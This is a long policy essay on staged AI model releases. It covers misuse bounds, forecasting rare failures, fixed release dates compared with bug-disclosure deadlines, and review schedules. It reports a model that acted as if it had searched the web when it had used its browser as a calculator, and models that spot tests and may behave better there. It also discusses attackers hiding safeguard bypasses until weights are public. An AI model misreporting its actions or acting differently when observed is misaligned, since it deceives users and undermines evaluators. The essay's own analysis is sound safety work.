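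The Middlebury centre fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the model could produce propaganda for each. Its researchers found that detectors were not very accurate on this text, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that extremists could misuse the model but gave no evidence that any had tried.

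OpenAI's new detector recognised about 95% of text from the full-size model, which OpenAI did not consider accurate enough to use alone. For example, suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and that a detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. If it were 99.9% accurate on both kinds of post, it would wrongly flag only 990. OpenAI published its detector to help researchers, and acknowledged that it would also help people trying to evade detection.

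OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat and that determined people could replicate a language model without OpenAI's help.

### Publicity, precedent and the limits of one case

Some researchers had called the February decision a publicity stunt. In reporting the charge, VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had changed its nonprofit status in March and had recently raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Other critics objected that secrecy harmed scientists who couldn't afford to reproduce the model. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but wondered whether the fanfare was warranted.

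Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that if researchers ever build artificial general intelligence, they will need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes AI research, and somebody has to create the ones that don't exist. This explains why OpenAI would stage the release of a model whose danger was doubtful, and it fits the company's decision to complete the release in November. But OpenAI could also have wanted attention. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging was of little use for a model that was so easy to replicate, but that it might make later developers consider the option.

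Solaiman found that limited or closed access to language models became more common between GPT-2's release in 2019 and 2022, especially for the larger models of big companies. But models also became more expensive and more commercially valuable over those years, which would have given companies a reason to close them even without GPT-2's example.

The GPT-2 release cannot show whether staging prevented harm, because nobody released an otherwise identical model all at once in February 2019 for comparison. The lack of known serious misuse over the nine months could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, but GPT-2 may also have been too weak to interest criminals, or they may have used it where OpenAI could not see them. The closest comparison is the Brown model, which was public for two to three months while OpenAI still withheld its own. OpenAI knew of no serious misuse at the end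 of that period either. This suggests that withholding the last version until November prevented little, although OpenAI could see no more of how people used copies of Brown's model than of how they used copies of its own.

The case does show that a developer can release a model in stages, find outside partners willing to study it, and persuade a few other groups to follow. Cornell's researchers could compare the full-size model with the smaller ones because they had access to it, and they did not need the public to have the 355-million version first. The public stages mostly showed what people had built and that no misuse was known. GPT-2 is therefore better evidence for giving vetted researchers early access than for publishing a model one size at a time.

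### How little a quiet stage proves

A developer that has seen no misuse will be tempted to conclude that the rate of misuse is close to zero. Suppose that each of *n* independent users has the same probability *p* of causing an incident. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still compatible with a quiet stage, at the usual 95% level, is the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

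(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for medical researchers in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have performed an operation on more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication. Drug safety specialists apply it to side effects that did not appear in trials (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*).

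If a model is released to 10,000 users without an incident, the upper bound on the share of harmful users is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, opening the model to 100 million people could admit 30,000 harmful users. To lower the bound to 100 harmful users among 100 million, the developer would need three million users in the early stage without an incident. Lowering it below one would take more than 300 million, over three times as many people as the later stage would admit. If one person could do catastrophic harm with a capability, no early stage is large enough for this kind of evidence to justify the next stage.

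The figure of 30,000 harmful users is an upper limit, not the number the developer should expect. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the upper bound in further calculations as a precaution can lead to bad decisions. They recommend starting from what is already known about the risk and revising that in light of the quiet period. Formulas intended to assume nothing don't solve the problem, because they give different answers. After 10,000 quiet users, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 10,000 harmful users among 100 million, while the Jeffreys prior, also a common choice, gives about 5,000. A developer with good reason to think that criminals want the model should start from a higher figure than either.

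The calculation also assumes that the developer would notice every incident. When researchers report that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a developer detects only a fraction *d* of incidents, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). The next table gives this bound for 10,000 users with no known incident.

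| Share of incidents the developer detects | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful users it allows among 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| Half | 0.06% | 60,000 |
| One in ten | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| One in a hundred | 3% | 3 million |

A developer that hosts its model and reads the logs may detect a fair share of misuse, but one that has published the weights sees only what reaches the news or online forums. OpenAI published the weights of every version of GPT-2, so almost any amount of misuse could have occurred even though it reported no strong evidence of it.

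Even perfect monitoring of an early stage predicts later misuse only if early and later users are alike. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in a thousand among the public would misuse a model, and that vetting keeps out 99% of those who would. A vetted group of 10,000 would then contain 0.1 such people on average, and the stage would pass without misuse about 90% of the time. Opening the model to 100 million unvetted people would still let in 100,000 who would misuse it.

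Attackers can also choose when to act. Someone who finds a way around the safeguards during a hosted stage has little reason to use it while the developer is watching and can fix the flaw. If the developer has announced that weights will follow, the attacker can wait for a copy that nobody monitors. Waiting makes the early stage look safer than it is, and better monitoring strengthens the incentive to wait. The figure 3/*n* also holds only if users act independently, but once one of them publishes a method of misuse, thousands can copy it the same day.

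### Forecasting from a small stage to a large one

The rule of three considers only whether something went wrong in each use. Developers can learn more from a small sample by measuring how close the model came to going wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a language model's answers are partly random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may answer it the thousandth time. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the share of answers to that query that contain the unwanted behaviour.

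Small elicitation probabilities add up. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and users send each one once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous. Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, similarly says that a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safeguards) that fails thousands of times in tests may work after a million attempts by the public.

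To forecast *p* for the worst query in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues first estimate *p* for each query in a small test. They convert each estimate into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ decreases roughly linearly as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one query in *n* would exceed. They then convert that score back into a probability, which is the forecast for a deployment of *n* queries.

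They tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of sizes and models they tried, the figure was 72%. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether some query would succeed more than half the time.

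A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but a developer with so rough an estimate of the risk is still better off than one who knows only that nothing happened. The study's design has more serious limits. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas widely used models answer billions of queries a day. The simulated attackers did not change tactics in response to the model, and the test queries came from the same source as the deployment queries. Jones and colleagues suggest small beta tests as a source of realistic queries, so developers could use an early stage to collect queries as well as to watch for incidents. But a beta test with vetted users would not provide attackers' queries.

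A later paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, finds that the forecasts tend to be too high, which is the safer direction. They can be too low when the small sample misses a rare group of inputs on which the model often fails. An early stage without attackers is likely to miss such a group. The paper also proposes a way to train models so that their failures are easier to forecast, but reports tests of it only in a password game and a simple simulated world.

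Other researchers estimate rare failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that makes harmful answers more common during testing, then corrects the estimate for that increase. With 500 samples, it can estimate the probability of a harmful answer that occurs about once in 10,000 tries. An ordinary set of 500 samples would include such an answer only about 5% of the time. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), precise estimates for individual queries could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues if used as inputs.

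A developer needs examples of a failure to design a safeguard against it, and knowing how often the failure occurs does not provide them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for finding realistic examples of rare behaviour without sampling enormous numbers of conversations. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which collects genuine examples by brute force and trains a copy of the model to produce more of them. That baseline needs some examples to start, so it is least useful for failures nobody has seen.

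OpenAI has tested a different approach on its own products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the unreleased model write a new one. They counted how often the new answers contained any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. They compared these predictions with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5 models.

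When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation is useful mainly when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

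The simulation badly missed one change, in which GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real service, some of which they have since fixed.

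Real conversations also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether it was looking at a test or at real use, it identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests but mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, laboratory results will make it look safer than it is. An early release stage gives the developer fresh real conversations, which produce more accurate predictions than old ones. Predictions from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

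Replayed conversations still cannot show much about the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for that afterwards. Oversampling would not help if the next stage gave the model new tools, because users of the old model never asked it to use them.

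## Release on a fixed date

If an early stage does not show a developer when the next one will be safe, the developer can choose a timed release, in which the next stage starts on a fixed date.

### Setting the clock

A developer might count the waiting period from the end of training, the first hosted preview, or the day it warns the people who must defend against the capability. Defenders can prepare only once they hear about the capability, so even a long wait can leave them little time. If a developer finishes a model on 1 January, plans to release it 90 days later and first tells software makers on 1 March, those companies have 31 days to prepare.

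The right length for the delay depends on how long the preparations take and how soon others will have the same capability. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on hacking tasks after four to seven months, so a one-year delay would probably last longer than the developer's lead. The developer also has to decide whom to warn. A public announcement alerts criminals as well as hospitals and software makers, but most of the people who need the warning would miss it if it were private.

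During the wait, defenders repair what they can and the developer tests the model. If nobody intervenes, the release goes ahead on the fixed date. A schedule can allow postponement, but it should specify beforehand who may postpone the release, on what evidence and for how long, because the date isn't a commitment if the developer can postpone at will.

When a minimum wait ends, by contrast, the developer may release but does not have to. If nobody decides, the capability stays withheld. In the earlier invented example, a developer that releases at once gets 4. One that waits one period for the test result and then decides gets 8, while one that must release in period two whatever the test shows gets −6.

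A binding date therefore makes sense only if people use the time to reduce the harm. They would have to cut the possible harm from 80 to below 30, the same reduction needed when a rival is certain to release the capability on that day.

### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

People who find flaws in other companies' software have used fixed dates for decades. They report a flaw privately to the vendor and say when they will publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used products for unknown flaws, made its 90-day deadline automatic in 2020. Before that, individual researchers had some discretion. The team's manager, Tim Willis, called the new rule "simple, consistent and fair", according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*.

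From 2021, if a vendor fixed a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the fix. In July 2025 the team also began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw to a vendor, which product was affected and when the 90 days would expire, but not where in the product the flaw was. Willis (2025) presented this as a trial.

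Project Zero replaced the 2021 rule on 13 November 2026, a date given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. How quickly the vendor fixes a flaw no longer affects when Project Zero publishes the details. Under the old rule, it published on day 50 if the vendor fixed the flaw on day 20, and on day 115 if the fix came on day 85. It now publishes on day 90 in both cases, and also if there is no fix.

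The other long-standing deadline is that of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between software vendors and the people who find flaws in their products. CERT/CC also publishes at its deadline whether or not a patch exists.

| Rule | Days from report to publication | What can change the date |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | Active attacks, an unusually serious or trivial threat, or a flaw that requires changing a technical standard |
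| Project Zero, since November 2026 | 90 | Active attacks, earlier publication by others, or a vendor's request to publish; in rare cases, extra time for hardware |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 | The same |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 | The same |

Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the team's reasons for using a fixed date. Language models help attackers find the same flaw during the wait and turn a published patch into an attack almost at once. The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one, and a fixed date removes the need to.

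Anthropic is also shortening its deadlines for the flaws it reports, to 30 days instead of 90 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Punto Informatico's *Dettagli sulle vulnerabilità dopo 30 giorni per colpa dell'AI* reports that the change takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic said that other people were rediscovering flaws more often. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's reward programme for reported flaws now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of that rise could come from more people sending reports, so it does not measure how quickly attackers find the same flaws.

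Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden switch to short deadlines would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and the team is phasing in the change. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects the maintainers of some software to burn out and give up. By the time Project Zero changed its policy in 2026, researchers had already found 100,000 flaws that year, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the company VulnCheck.

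### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

The main statistical evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by the economist Ashish Arora and his colleagues. They combined records from CERT/CC with those from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and estimated that publication of a flaw made a vendor that had not yet patched it nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others.

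Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day. The chance of a patch within 90 days would be about 60%, and the average wait would be 100 days. If the daily chance were 2.5%, the chance of a patch within 90 days would rise to about 90%, and the average wait would fall to 40 days.

Arora and colleagues did not randomize which flaws became public, so their estimate is too high if flaws that leak early also tend to be easier to fix. The estimate also measures the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is supposed to make vendors act before publication. Project Zero's figures come closer to testing the effect of a deadline. Vendors fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that it reported under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average time to a fix was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. But Project Zero had no comparison group of vendors without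 a deadline, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model in which a vendor chooses when to release a patch and a public body chooses when to publish the flaw. The vendor typically patches later than would be best for society because it bears only part of its customers' losses. A shorter deadline can correct this delay, and in the model a longer deadline did not always produce a better patch.

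Publishing a flaw can also increase attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured this effect in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, using data from honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks. Attacks on a flaw gradually increased after it became public. When a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret, attacks jumped and then declined. These studies use data from the early 2000s, before language models could write exploits, so the jump may be faster and larger today.

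### Where the comparison breaks down

When Project Zero reports a flaw in a browser, one company can write the fix, and that company looks bad if it misses the deadline. No single company is responsible for defending against a general ability to write exploits or convincing fraud. Banks, schools and software maintainers would each have to prepare for a different part of the problem, and few would face blame for being late. The increase that Arora and colleagues measured depends on pressure that a model's release date would not put on anyone in particular. The comparison works better for individual flaws that a model has found, because each has a vendor.

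Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but it also lets users switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks. Publishing model weights gives both attackers and defenders a tool, but a hospital can't work out what to change just from knowing that criminals have it.

Project Zero does not let a flaw's severity affect the disclosure date, because severity does not change how likely attackers are to find the flaw. This rule is reasonable if severity increases the danger of secrecy and of publication by the same factor, since the best date then stays the same. But releasing a more dangerous model does more harm without bringing more benefit. A developer that gave every model the same wait would hold harmless ones too long or release dangerous ones too soon.

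Project Zero also sets deadlines for other companies' products and has no sales that depend on the date. An AI developer sets its own date and may earn money by releasing early or, if customers pay for hosted access, by releasing late.

### Dated releases of weights

The Beijing company Moonshot AI opened hosted access to its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The Indian Express reported at the time that the company planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* confirms that Moonshot kept to this date, publishing them on Wednesday 4 November. A Chinese report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, dates both the launch and the publication one day later, which the time difference would explain.

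Moonshot's main precaution, taken before the countdown to release began, was to remove data about computer security from the model's training. The company says it aims not to extend the frontier of hacking ability with open weights. On its own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified the scores. The 12 days between hosted access and publication were too short for most outsiders to prepare. The model's size gave some protection, since the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, and consumer graphics cards cannot run it. A criminal group could still run it on large rented servers.

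The French company Mistral opened a hosted preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the weights would follow on 27 October, after three weeks of real-world testing. Security companies, government agencies and some developers would get a less restricted version. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the weights came out on 29 October, two days late. *Welcome Le Chonk* (merve, 2026) announced them on Hugging Face the same day.

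Mistral kept training the model throughout the three weeks, so the published version differed from the one that people had begun testing. Its score on a test of coding in a terminal rose from 28% to 41% in that time. Mistral says that the final version refused 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, slightly more than the preview, and that security companies evaluated the model during the interval. But nobody could have tested the final version for the full three weeks, because it did not exist until near the end. For the wait to count as a test, a developer has to stop changing the model when the wait begins, or restart the wait after each large change.

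Elon Musk's company xAI made a vaguer promise in August 2025. When it published the weights of Grok 2.5, Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, or around February 2026. xAI does not appear to have published them by then, and because Musk gave no exact date, it is hard to say when the release became late.

Moonshot waited 12 days, Mistral waited 23, and Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. All three waits were shorter than 30 days, a deadline that software vendors are not yet ready to accept for repairing a single flaw. The waits gave the developers time to test the service and gather feedback, but were too short to serve as an adaptation buffer for the public.

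### Waits before a model helps build its successor

Fixed waits can also apply to a developer's own use of a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a short version voluntarily. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that staff may still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use.

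Anthropic could still sell a model to customers on the first day of this wait, while its own researchers would have to wait two weeks before using it to build a better one. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for models with much greater capabilities would not restrict public release either. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the responsible agency could extend this legal wait, so it would be a minimum wait rather than a date on which capability research must begin.

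Anthropic's wait is meant to give people time to examine a new model before it speeds up work on the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

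Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait far too short. If rapid self-improvement took six more generations of models to reach dangerous levels, which he thinks is optimistic, the six waits would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to roughly 12 to 18 months. The real slowdown would be smaller than either total, because the previous model can continue doing research while the new one is held back.

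The rule also depends on Anthropic's interpretation of when training has ended, which models advance the frontier and what counts as safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the exemption depends on the line between safety and capability work, and that outsiders cannot check the company's calendar. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and evaluators with access to internal records could verify a 14-day wait more easily than the public.

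A longer wait would put a company acting alone at a disadvantage. Mathur reports that the leading US developers are often a few months apart, so waiting 60 to 90 days could use up much of a company's lead. Amodei wants a law partly because voluntary commitments do not bind competitors.

### The 60-day pause on H5N1 research

A fixed date can arrive before people have solved the problem, as influenza researchers found in 2012. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which biologists use as stand-ins for humans. A US advisory board had asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. On 20 January, 39 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could make the virus more transmissible between mammals, to give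 governments and scientific organisations time to discuss the benefits and risks.

The 60 days ran out in March without agreed safety rules for such experiments. A World Health Organization meeting in February had already recommended a longer pause, and the researchers continued their pause. The advisory board accepted revised versions of both papers at the end of March, and the journals published them in May and June, but governments were still working on the conditions for new experiments.

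The researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013, just over a year after it began, but said that work should resume only where governments had decided on the conditions. Scientists in the United States, or with US funding, had to wait for new guidelines, which came out in February.

The researchers chose 60 days, but the work that had to happen in that time depended on ministries and funding agencies with their own timetables. If the rule had obliged laboratories to restart on day 61, they would have done so without the safety conditions in place. The pause concerned research, but a fixed date for releasing a finished product could create the same problem. The pause lasted because its members could agree to extend it. That would be harder for AI companies, since any one of them could gain customers by refusing.

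### What predictability costs

A hospital that knows a release date can schedule software updates and extra staff for that week. A fixed date also makes delay visible, as it did when Mistral missed its date. A company that earns money from hosted access has a reason to keep finding safety reasons not to publish the weights, and without a date, outsiders cannot easily tell whether those reasons are genuine.

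Attackers can read the same announcement. They learn little from a notice that a software flaw's secret details will be published in 90 days, but a hosted preview of a model lets them find out what it does well and use harmless-looking requests to build their tools around it before the weights come out.

Deadlines can also lead people to work on the wrong things. Software vendors told Project Zero that a strict deadline could make them fix the flaws it reported first, even when other flaws were more severe. A developer approaching its own release date has a similar reason to run the tests that will finish in time and drop slower ones, which may examine the worst harms.

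The most serious drawback of a binding date is that the release goes ahead whatever people learn during the wait. A stop clause, which cancels the release if tests find serious danger, removes much of this problem, but the release still goes ahead if the tests are inconclusive. Suppose that in the invented example the test is inconclusive with probability *u* and otherwise always right. With a minimum wait, an inconclusive test means no release, so the plan is worth 8(1 − *u*). With a date and a stop clause, an inconclusive test means a release worth −6, so the plan is worth 8(1 − *u*) − 6*u*, or 8 − 14*u*. If three tests in ten are inconclusive, the minimum wait is worth 5.6 and the date with a stop clause is worth 3.8, slightly less than the 4 from releasing at once.

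The comparison reverses if defenders have used the time to reduce the possible harm from 80 to below 50. Releasing without a test result is then worth more than withholding, so the fixed date has the better default.

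## Periodic reassessment

A developer that keeps withholding a capability after an inconclusive test has to decide when to review it again. Under periodic reassessment, the developer sets the interval between reviews in advance and moves to the next stage of release only when a review finds the risk low enough.

### One review cycle

Suppose a company has a model that can write exploits. Vetted security firms already use it, and every two months the company reviews whether to open hosted access to the public. Before the first review, the company writes down a readiness condition, for example that its filters must stop at least 99% of hired attackers' attempts to get a working exploit. If it set the condition after seeing the results, it could choose one that the model already met.

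Staff then collect evidence. Capability tests show what the model could do for an attacker, and staff need to repeat them whenever the model or its tools change. Safeguard tests measure how often attackers get past the filters. Misuse reports show what current users have tried, although a lack of reports from a small vetted group proves little. The security firms can report how many of the flaws they found have a patch that users have installed. The company also checks what rivals offer, since that affects the marginal risk.

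How much a safeguard test reveals depends on the skill of the attackers. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for such discoveries. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated attack system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters from 20 April to 11 September. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, though it had named the comparison beforehand.

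Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

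Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists its own limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and no substitute for an independent reviewer. Anthropic publishes the report with redactions and discloses that each redaction exists.

If the evidence is inconclusive, the capability stays withheld until the next review. OpenAI applies a similar default when it monitors its own models at work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

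### How long to wait between reviews

Frequent reviews take up staff time, while infrequent ones leave a capability unused after it has become safe to release. Suppose that the capability takes *M* months on average to become ready, that each review costs *c*, and that each month of needless withholding costs *d*. With a review every *T* months, the company holds about *M*/*T* reviews before the capability is ready, at a cost of *cM*/*T*. Readiness comes on average halfway between two reviews, so the company then withholds the capability needlessly for *T*/2 months, at a cost of *dT*/2. The total is about

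*C*(*T*) = *cM*/*T* + *dT*/2

Lengthening the interval slightly changes this total at the rate −*cM*/*T*² + *d*/2. The total is lowest where that rate is zero:

*T* = √(2*cM*/*d*)

With invented values of *M* = 6, *c* = 1 and *d* = 3, the best interval is √4, or two months. The total cost is then 6, split equally between reviews and waiting. Monthly reviews would raise the total to 7.5, and six-monthly reviews would raise it to 10. Ovadya and Whittlestone also used a two-month interval as an illustration, but other values would give a different result.

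Inventory planners use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at a time. Rough estimates work well in it because it takes a square root. If a review costs four times what the company estimated, the best interval only doubles. Using an interval twice as long as the best one raises the total cost by only a quarter, from 6 to 7.5.

The formula's most serious omission is reviewer error. Suppose a review passes an unready system with probability α, and the resulting release does harm *H*. The expected loss from each review of an unready system is then *c* + α*H*, and the best interval becomes roughly √(2(*c* + α*H*)*M*/*d*). If α is 5% and *H* is 60, this is four months instead of two. The interval is longer because each extra review is another chance to release a dangerous system.

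If reviewers sometimes fail a ready system, shorter review intervals are better, because the system has to wait a whole interval for another chance. If they fail a ready system 20% of the time but never pass an unready one, the best interval falls to about 1.6 months. If they also sometimes pass unready systems, it is about 3.3 months.

The quality of a review can also depend on the interval. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required comprehensive tests every three months. The company changed this to six in October 2024 after finding that the shorter interval forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of more thorough ones and better methods. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that one round of tests finished three days late because staff wanted more time to draw out the model's full abilities. Those tests were meant to detect when a model became dangerous, so too long an interval risked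 missing a danger rather than prolonging a needless delay. The formula still applies if *d* stands for the monthly harm from an undetected danger. In that case, doubling the interval makes sense if a proper review takes four times the resources Anthropic first assumed.

A rival can end the process early by releasing an equivalent capability. Measured lead times on hacking tasks are four to seven months, so a company that reviews every two months gets two or three reviews before it should expect an equivalent to be publicly available. A capability that was ready for release can also stop being ready, for example when somebody discovers a new way around the filters. If the company still hosts the model, it can close access again after a bad review.

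### The cost of repeated looks

A 5% chance of wrongly passing an unready system sounds small, but it applies at every review. If the system stays unready through twelve independent reviews, which take two years at two-month intervals, the chance of at least one wrong pass is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

Because a capability that is correctly withheld comes up for review again, a single mistaken approval at any review is enough to release it. This risk is more serious when the developer cannot reverse the release.

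Medical researchers face the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends. They usually call a treatment effective if a useless one would produce a result at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. If they apply this threshold at every look and stop as soon as the results meet it, they will call useless treatments effective more than 5% of the time. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969) that five equally spaced looks raise the error rate to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. The rates would be 23% and 40% if the looks were independent, but each look includes all the earlier patients, so successive results tend to agree.

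Statisticians responded with stricter thresholds for each look, to keep the chance of error across the whole trial at 5%. Pocock (1977) proposed using the same strict threshold every time. O'Brien and Fleming (1979) made the early thresholds extremely strict and the last one close to the usual one. The table gives the thresholds for five looks.

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
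|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Chance of error over all five | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Under the second method, researchers can stop after the first look only if the evidence is overwhelming. Lan and DeMets (1983) later showed how to allocate the 5% over time, which lets researchers add a look or move one. A developer that holds extra reviews after an incident or a rival's release would need this flexibility.

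There is a strong case for strict early reviews of dangerous capabilities, because a new safeguard is unlikely to be ready at once. Suppose that safeguards take six months on average to become ready, that those not yet ready have the same chance of becoming ready each month, and that reviewers pass 90% of ready safeguards and 5% of unready ones. If the first review takes place after one month, 23% of the safeguards that pass will be unready, compared with 3% if it takes place after six months.

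A developer can apply a stricter threshold by running more tests. Suppose an unready filter lets through 1% of attacks, and reviewers pass a filter only if it stops all of 300 fresh attacks. The unready filter has about a 5% chance of passing each review (0.99³⁰⁰), which gives it the 46% chance above of passing at least one of twelve reviews. If each review uses 543 attacks instead, those chances fall to 0.43% and 5%. Less than twice as much testing per review therefore cuts the total risk by a factor of nine.

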